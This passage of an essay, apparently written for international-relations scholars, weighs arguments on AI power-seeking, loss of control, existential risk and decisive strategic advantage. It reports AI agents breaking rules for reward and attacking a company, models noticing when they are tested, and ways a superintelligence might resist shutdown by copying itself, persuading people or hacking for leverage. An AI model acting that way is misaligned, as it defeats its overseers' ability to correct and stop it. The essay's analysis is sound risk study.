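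GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence of how a system would act when a bad plan was the easiest way to succeed. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models often did something different from what they had announced. Rendall and colleagues add that a system might know what its designers really want and still follow the objective they gave it. They cite the Hugging Face incident as a case in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both reward hacking and "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Still, breaking rules to finish a task is far less extreme than being willing to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree stands.

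The claim that such systems will seek power rests on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad's main objection is that the term covers three different claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents will actually pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The first claim is plausible, but it does not imply the second, let alone the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

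Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. A small example shows the central idea of an influential 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine others open. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will prefer to keep running in nine cases out of ten. But developers try to train systems that accept shutdown rather than picking goals at random, so the actual odds depend on how often that training fails. Thorstad concludes that theorems of this kind do not establish the catastrophic claim either.

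Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which Thorstad's bank robber does not. Carlsmith could also reply that a few very capable AI systems seeking power might be enough for the argument, even if most systems don't.

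Rendall and colleagues note that the case for expecting AI to seek power resembles neorealism, the form of realism that explains state behaviour as a result of anarchy. Both predict that actors with different goals will behave alike. Offensive realists expect great powers to seek dominance, while defensive realists think that most states stop seeking power once they feel secure. Thorstad's third claim corresponds to the offensive version, so an IR scholar who rejects offensive realism for states should want more evidence before accepting the claim about machines.

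The last claim is that a capable system could resist correction. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could avoid being switched off by copying itself across the internet, talking people into leaving it on, or breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. It might even send its code to a weak government with a promise of world domination. Their argument depends on the system already being superintelligent and having access to the outside world. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control requires deployment conditions that make it possible, as well as dangerous capabilities and a tendency to use them. Owners shape those conditions when they decide what a system can reach and what it may do without permission. How careful they will be depends partly on competition, a subject IR scholars know well.

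Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three authors independently scored whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully and would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. The evidence was mixed on whether systems can copy themselves, and leaned slightly against the idea that they understand their own situation. They also graded the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability.

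Half of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the six chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both facts make such a modest verdict surprising. However, the studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues also found that no study gave strong evidence about behaviour outside artificial settings. The Hugging Face hack provides some evidence, since the agents attacked a real company, but it is a single incident and does not show that the agents sought lasting power.

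### Building only tools

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested to AI safety researchers that developers could build only tools to avoid the risks of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that a program searching widely enough for solutions may find one that nobody intended. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services, with no single agent in charge.

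Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that this could work. Many valuable tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning. Specialised systems may do a job more efficiently than general ones, and fear of agents could push developers towards other designs. But he also sees strong pressures towards building agents. Many jobs that people want done, such as running a project, involve planning. The most efficient way to train a useful system may produce an agent even if other methods exist, and systems may begin to plan as a by-product of becoming more sophisticated.

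It is also hard to say which designs count as tools. Carlsmith notes that a system that only answers questions can still be an agent if it plans its answers to achieve something. Systems that do not plan could also form an agent when they work together. A ban on agents would have to cover both cases, and inspectors cannot always tell from the outside whether a system plans.

So far, the market has favoured agents. Bengio and colleagues describe agents that can plan as a major focus of development, although they also mention research on separating predictive ability from agency. The tool proposal would face another problem in military use, because a system that displays options and waits for an officer will be slower than one that acts, and a government may not accept the delay unless its rivals do too.

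### What AI experts believe

Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two groups of correlated beliefs. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that humans could switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field inferred these groups from correlations between answers, without a formal cluster analysis, so the survey does not show that most experts belong to one camp or the other.

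**Agreement with five statements in Field's survey (group averages, from 1 = strongly disagree to 5 = strongly agree)**

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
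| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages suggest that the labels are slightly misleading. Safety researchers and academics differ by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge and half a point on whether AI will lack goals, but by more than one and a half points on whether people can always switch off a misbehaving system. The groups seem to disagree less about whether AI will be an agent than about whether humans could control one.

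The sample can't support much more than that. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so the group seems to have had just seven people. People with strong opinions about AI risk may also have been more likely to answer.

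Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who did were less likely to think that future AI would have no goals (29%, against 41% of the others). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about AI may simply read more about it. Respondents also read a short passage, in some cases a warning from Stuart Russell or another writer, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages are a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The survey did not target IR scholars, so it cannot show whether they divide in the same way.

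### Three cases

A targeting aid that marks possible targets in surveillance images for an officer, who decides whether to fire, is a tool because it classifies images and makes no plans. Erskine's worry about automation bias applies directly to it. She discusses the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun whose operator must enter a password and then give a manual command before it can shoot. These steps achieve little if the operator approves whatever the machine proposes. To explain a wrongful strike made with the targeting aid, an investigator would have to look at the officer's training, orders and time to decide.

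AI safety research can still help with such a case. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Developers who rewarded a targeting aid whenever officers accepted its suggestions could likewise make it more convincing but no more accurate, even if it was not an agent.

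In the second case, a government orders a cyber agent to map a rival's military network without disturbing it. The agent breaks into the rival's early-warning system because that lets it finish the map sooner. The rival takes the intrusion as preparation for a nuclear strike. If the government says that the software acted on its own, the rival's leaders will probably not believe it, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing. An IR scholar can explain why the denial fails and why the crisis gets worse. Erskine would add that the state remains responsible.

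But neither point explains why the agent broke its instructions or how to prevent a repeat. States have long had trouble with commanders and proxy forces that exceed their orders, but they can punish one to deter others. Shutting down one copy of an AI agent won't deter the other copies if they had the same training. The government would have to find out what that training rewarded. This case requires both kinds of analysis, and the Hugging Face hack suggests that it is no longer far-fetched.

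In the third case, a faction within a government uses a very capable AI system to seize permanent power. The system finds weaknesses in networks, designs weapons and writes propaganda on request, but people supply the goals and the plan. Carlsmith argues that systems that do not seek power are easier to contain, because they will not resist when humans try to stop them. Here, however, the faction would resist any attempt to stop the system. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) warn that human control of AGI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and that probably nobody could be trusted with it. Better alignment might even increase the danger, because a usurper needs a system that obeys.

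The faction and its machine may together form a single agent with all the properties that Carlsmith fears, but the remedies differ. Conspirators have to communicate, any of them might defect, and they can direct only so many systems at once. Police, courts and access controls can exploit these weaknesses, whereas a misaligned AI agent calls for better training and monitoring.

This catastrophe could also happen more slowly, without any user or AI system intending it. In what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people hand over so many important decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. IR scholars are used to such unintended outcomes, because the security dilemma also produces wars that neither side wanted.

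### What each assumption hides

Anyone who assumes AI is a tool will look for a government or company behind every harm, and will usually find one. But they may mistake an agent's unauthorised act for its owner's policy, and respond with threats that cannot change how the agent behaves. They may also overlook a danger that rival states share. If two rivals train agents by similar methods, both could lose control of their agents in similar ways, whichever state is ahead.

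Analysts who assume that AI is an agent can overlook the people who built and deployed it. Those people chose the task, gave the system its permissions and decided how closely to watch it. In its account of the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI discusses what its safeguards covered as well as its agents' misalignment. An analyst who looked only at the agents' goals would miss the company's decisions about what to monitor.

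## Whose survival is at stake: national security and existential risk

Two analysts can agree about what an AI system might do and still disagree about how much it matters, because they want to protect different things. Most IR scholars start from the security of a state, meaning its citizens, territory and independence. AI safety researchers who fear extinction want to protect humanity as a whole, and many of them include people who will live in the distant future.

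The aims of protecting a state and protecting humanity usually align, since no state can outlive humanity. They conflict when a government could improve its own position by taking a risk that everyone shares. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The warning recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The officials' country would get most of the benefit if the gamble succeeded, but people everywhere would share the loss if it failed.

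### What makes a risk existential

Under Bostrom's standard 2013 definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for a desirable future. This covers extinction, but also worlds in which people survive and can never recover, such as a permanent global tyranny. A dark age of five hundred years would be a disaster, but not an existential one if civilisation eventually recovered. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the idea to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

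A global catastrophe can be much less severe than an existential one. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that ten million deaths would be enough. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold when asking American security practitioners about an AI-caused catastrophe. The Second World War killed several times that number, and the world's population was growing again within a few years. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and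 the 99% war.

Most of a country's people can survive a national defeat or the collapse of their regime. Germany lost its war, its government and its independence in 1945, but most Germans survived. The Soviet Union disappeared in 1991 without a major war. When a government calls a rival's missiles an "existential threat", it usually means a threat to its state, or sometimes only to the government itself. A government that used AI to rule the whole world forever would be secure, but by Bostrom's definition its rule might be an existential catastrophe, because it could ruin humanity's future without killing anyone.

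### The expected-value argument

An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of ten million deaths, for example, amounts to one million expected deaths. A small chance of extinction can outweigh a large chance of a milder disaster in this calculation, but the result depends on whose lives are counted.

Suppose a country of 340 million people can fund only one of two programmes. One would remove a 10% chance of a war that would kill ten million of its citizens and nobody else. The other would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%.

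**Expected lives saved by each programme**

| Whose lives count | War programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| The country's citizens | 1 million | 340,000 |
| Everyone alive (8 billion people) | 1 million | 8 million |
| Everyone alive and a trillion future people | 1 million | About 1 billion |

*Invented figures. The table leaves out any descendants that the war's victims would have had.*

A government that accepts every estimate about AI will still choose the war programme if it counts only its own citizens, while someone who counts all living people equally will choose the AI programme. So a dispute about AI policy can stem from disagreement about whose deaths matter, even if it appears to be about the technology.

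Counting future people greatly widens the gap between a threat to one nation and a threat to humanity. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth could support at least ten million billion more human lives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. But many people who worry about AI do not rely on counting future lives. A 5% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 400 million people alive today.

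One objection is that the probabilities are invented. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of AI takeovers. If the AI programme were a tenth as effective as the example assumes, it would save 800,000 living people, fewer than the war programme. But if a trillion future people are counted, the AI programme would still match the war programme even if its estimated effectiveness were a thousand times too high. Critics see this as a flaw, because any story with a big enough payoff would take priority. Bostrom himself described the problem in 2009 as "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger talks a philosopher into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

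Defenders reply that the probabilities for AI are not tiny, and that even a government that refuses to name a number makes a judgement about the risk when it decides how much to spend. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran it, point to the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, Compton had to judge the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is only partly useful, because Compton's colleagues could calculate those odds from measured properties of atomic nuclei, and nobody has comparable equations for the goals a future AI system will have.

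Another objection is that a focus on extinction draws attention from more likely harms. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and adds that some people use talk of extinction as a smokescreen. Katja Grace, whose survey he was criticising, answers that the different concerns add up to a general case for care. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the survey's full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and these give her some support, since researchers can evidently worry about both kinds of harm. More than half of them gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance, and 86% of those who answered a separate question thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But van Erven's objection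 still applies to legislators, who have limited time and money.

The most serious objection is that if extinction outweighs every other harm, the argument could justify almost anything, including bombing data centres or putting every programmer under surveillance. Fearon makes a version of this point in his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If analysts may imagine any power for AGI that physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

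One reply is that a proper calculation includes the damage done by the extreme measure. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. This reply weakens as the estimated risk from AI rises, so anyone who thinks extinction is likely needs another. Many ethicists would reply that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and a person can accept that limit and still treat extinction as a top priority. Neither reply guarantees that a frightened government would show restraint.

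### IR's own thinking about human survival

In 2021 Jenny Xiao, the IR doctoral student cited earlier, argued that her field pays too little attention to existential risk. She had been reading Ord's book and was surprised that IR scholars had said so little about the subject. In her view, this is because realists, liberals and constructivists all study the national interest closely and overlook humanity's shared future. They also define that interest narrowly, in terms of military power, alliances and trade, which encourages short-term thinking.

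Xiao's main example was Jervis, who argued that nuclear weapons had made war between nuclear powers unwinnable because each side would lose too much. Xiao pointed out that this argument covers the losses of the countries at war but not those of humanity. A nuclear winter that starved neutral countries would count only if the warring countries cared about them. Still, she did not want to abandon the national interest. She thought that people who want to protect humanity should work with states as they are, and that they could learn how from IR theory.

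In a discussion under the post, she considered how well IR theory would apply after disasters of different sizes. The mildest was a pandemic that killed half of humanity, and the worst left only 800,000 people alive. She suggested that the theory would apply less as the death toll rose, because survivors might stop thinking of themselves as members of nations. She was very unsure about this, but it helps explain why the most extreme risks can seem to fall outside a field that studies relations between states.

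Some prominent IR theorists did write about human survival. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, argued later that decade that the territorial state had lost its purpose. States had won people's loyalty by protecting them behind a "hard shell" of borders and fortifications, but bombers and missiles could now fly over it. If no state could protect its people, Herz reasoned, each state's interest in survival had merged with humanity's. He partly retreated from this argument in 1968, when he saw that states were as strong as ever, but he returned to human survival late in life. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of his generation, wrote in 1961 that nuclear war would make even death meaningless, because nobody would remain to remember the dead. This is close to the modern argument about future generations.

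Daniel Deudney developed a similar idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that anarchy is tolerable only while the actors in it cannot easily destroy each other. Nuclear weapons let states destroy each other anywhere on the planet, so states need to bind one another. He preferred arms control and mutual restraints to a world state, which could itself become a tyranny. His later article with Devanshu Singh on superintelligence extends this concern to AI.

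Xiao is right about Jervis's argument and about much of the field's recent work on AI, but she overlooks a line of IR thought older than the term "existential risk". AI safety researchers could learn from its history. Herz expected states to change because they could no longer do their job, but most states did not change.

### Why states rarely act to protect humanity

IR scholars also use securitisation theory to explain how people come to treat something as a threat to everyone. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the basic idea in 1998. A leader declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, conscription or emergency powers. The theory explains how such claims succeed, whether or not they are true.

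In 2009, Buzan and Wæver extended the idea to threats against something larger than a nation, which they called "macrosecuritisation". During the Cold War, for example, each bloc claimed to be defending a whole way of life. In its widest form, the threat is to humanity itself, as in campaigns against nuclear weapons. Wæver and other securitisation theorists have long been wary of emergency politics, so they share Fearon's unease about extreme measures. On AI, however, states have so far shown much more sign of doing too little together than too much.

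The classic failure of international control was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United States proposal to put all dangerous work on atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for cheating. Each government feared being left exposed while the other kept its weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

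Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied post-1945 efforts of this kind, blamed their failures mostly on rivalry between great powers. Leaders may agree that a weapon endangers all of humanity, but if they see each other as enemies, they soon treat it as something they must get first. Buzan and Wæver suggest a further reason, which is that humanity lacks the rivals that help nations hold people's loyalty.

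Rendall's 2026 article on the history of the bomb links the failure to technological lock-in, the tendency for a technology to become harder to give up as institutions come to depend on it. Rendall and colleagues argue that the absence of nuclear war has made states complacent. States behave as if deterrence will work for ever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. With a steady 1% chance of war each year, for instance, the chance of at least one war is 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls much, but governments have done little to ensure that it does. Rendall and colleagues fear that early success in aligning AGI could make people complacent in the same way.

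Cooperation against a shared danger sometimes works. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But few companies made those chemicals, substitutes were available, and no army needed them to win a war. Advanced AI could bring both profit and military power, so in these respects it looks more like nuclear weapons.

The 2023 statement on extinction risk by the Center for AI Safety was an attempt at macrosecuritisation, and many Americans accepted it in principle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% of whom agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom agreed. The idea reached a wider audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate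 breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. But it is much easier for voters to agree that something should be a global priority than to accept limits on their own country. Among the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons. Yet they rated international coordination as the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly what Sears would have predicted.

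### Threats that nobody can yet conceive of

Superintelligence poses a further difficulty, because nobody can describe in detail what it would do. In a passage on method in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon asks how to define something we cannot yet conceive of. He writes that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more a placeholder than a definition, and he doubts that anyone can do better. He suggests starting with what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light or foresee where a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss. Nor could it discover the one correct way to share out health care, because that depends on people's values.

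To Rendall and colleagues, Fearon seems to use his question as a reason to discount the threat. They reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. They add that, given the stakes, ignoring warnings about AGI would be foolish even for someone who thinks the warnings are probably unfounded.

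Their logic is sound, but it may not apply to Fearon. His chapter begins with five security problems that two RAND researchers expect from AGI. One is the emergence of artificial entities "with their own agency to threaten global security", the danger that most worries Rendall and colleagues. Fearon says he has no considered views on that one. He is writing about what states and terrorists could do with AGI, so his doubts about definitions do not imply that a misaligned system is unlikely.

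The virus example is also weaker than it looks. People saw epidemics kill their neighbours long before anyone knew what a virus was, whereas there are detailed explanations of how superintelligence could kill people but no past cases. Being hard to imagine makes a threat neither probable nor improbable, so any estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as how current systems behave when a rule prevents them from reaching a goal.

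Fearon's argument is stronger on policy. If nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, nobody knows which defences would stop it. Rendall and colleagues compare humans who speculate about its powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might correctly conclude that humans cannot break the laws of physics and still have no protection against a rifle. But by the same analogy, the gorillas could not have planned a useful defence. This favours measures that people can take before a superintelligence exists and without knowing its powers, such as the shared research on AI safety that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

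### What surveys have found

Surveys show who worries about humanity and who worries about a country, though they cannot determine how likely a catastrophe is. Field asked experts whether they agreed with certain claims about AI, whereas respondents to the surveys below gave probabilities or named their greatest worry.

**Three surveys of opinion on catastrophic risk from AI**

| Survey | Who answered | What they were estimating or naming | Result |
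|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* | AI researchers in more than 90 countries (3,718 answers) | What worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
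| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US security practitioners and experts, April to July 2026 | Chance that AI causes a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% said at least 10% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The same group | Chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% put the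 chance at 10% or more.

The survey's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume the arrival of a machine that not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Other critics noted that the organisers had received money from funders linked to effective altruism and had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

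Dietterich's point about the assumption does not fully explain the results. The direct questions asked about "future AI advances" or a failure to control AI, without telling people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the answers were at least as gloomy. His doubts about careful analysis are harder to answer, because the responses shifted so much with the wording that they are rough impressions. When asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, 47% of respondents said 10% or more. When a separate question covered only cases in which humans failed to control AI, 51% did. The gap could be chance, but the narrower danger should have produced lower numbers. The researchers also gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines doing all jobs until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the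 same.

Other forecasters give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting short-term events. Nobody knows whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to a question like this. The answers from AI researchers are also now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round in 2024, with results still to come at the time of writing.

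For the second survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk came sixteenth, behind malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), among others. Karanam concludes that the results correct the media hype about extinction. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name misinformation as the bigger worry, so the UCL results do not contradict those of Grace and colleagues. The team also coded some closely related answers separately from existential risk, including alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Only 0.2% of answers, from about seven people, fell under geopolitics. By this measure, AI researchers worry even less about the main subject of IR than about extinction, although some answers about malicious use mentioned armed forces.

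The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues with support from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. The think tank's staff invited 350 people through professional networks and offered $150 to those who finished. Of the 111 who did, 87% had worked for the US government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important issue. But Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before the Hugging Face hack became public. People surveyed later might have been more worried.

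When these practitioners ranked AI's threats to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, although the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Most thought extinction very unlikely. These answers are consistent only if many respondents think humans could lose control of AI without large numbers of people dying. Carlsmith, by contrast, counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

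The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity made the survey results sound firmer than they were. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave for this outcome. The headline finding, that 61% judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept, comes from the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit. Of these, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16% placed the two in the same range. So only about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought the risk exceeded what they would accept.

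Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group of respondents, 35%, said less than 1%, and 24% were too unsure to name a figure. But 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Although the catastrophe they had in mind was ten million deaths rather than extinction, some were evidently willing to make a bargain much like the one that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared.

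None of these surveys was designed to sample IR scholars. The obvious source for their views is the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, which has polled IR faculty since 2004. It is unclear whether TRIP has ever asked them about extinction risk from AI, and Rendall and colleagues do not cite such a figure, though it would have been useful to them. Without it, nobody can say how many IR scholars leave extinction aside because they think it is unlikely, and how many because they think the subject belongs to other fields.

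## What a lead in AI would be worth

A government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has a strong reason to get there first, or to attack a rival that is about to. It can be patient if it expects the winner to gain only a richer economy and somewhat better weapons. Many arguments about AI and war therefore depend on how much a lead would be worth.

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with such an advantage could form what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems, which in IR terms would replace anarchy with hierarchy.

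This is a very high standard, and what meets it depends on the situation. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power must itself be safe from attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other but not rule it.

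The route from a lead in AI to world domination has four steps. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up. The leading project pulls further ahead because it benefits first. It uses its better AI to invent weapons or defences that rivals cannot match, and then imposes its will.

Historically, leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest competitors, and Bostrom argued that such a lead matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. But the follower will still reach the leader's current level in six months, so the leader has only that long to make its advantage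 permanent.

One of the first objections came from within AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in a guest section of Grace's post that new technologies usually spread, because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A reader replied that a project would only need to match the world's armies, or could steal what it needed. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it rob them. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump could be decisive.

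### Aschenbrenner's case for American primacy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used these steps to argue for American primacy. In "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists will make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough.

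Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to work against nuclear powers too. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. A dictator with such power could also make his rule permanent, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel. In the "Parting Thoughts" section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism" and gives "America must lead" as one of its tenets.

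He also argues that a lead would make AI safer. The United States could pause for six months at a critical moment to work on alignment if it were two years ahead, but it would have no margin if it were only two months ahead. He considers an early treaty fanciful because either side could break it and race ahead. He writes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

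This offer has a problem that Fearon described in his 1995 article on the causes of war. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to behave well afterwards, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before that happens. Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this danger and warns of tremendous incentives to strike first, but his plan would delay the offer until China had good reason to doubt it.

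The Gulf War is also an awkward precedent. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology produced such lopsided losses only because Iraq also made serious mistakes, such as preparing its defensive positions badly. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, which left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

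In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so he means the claim to apply no matter how capable AI becomes.

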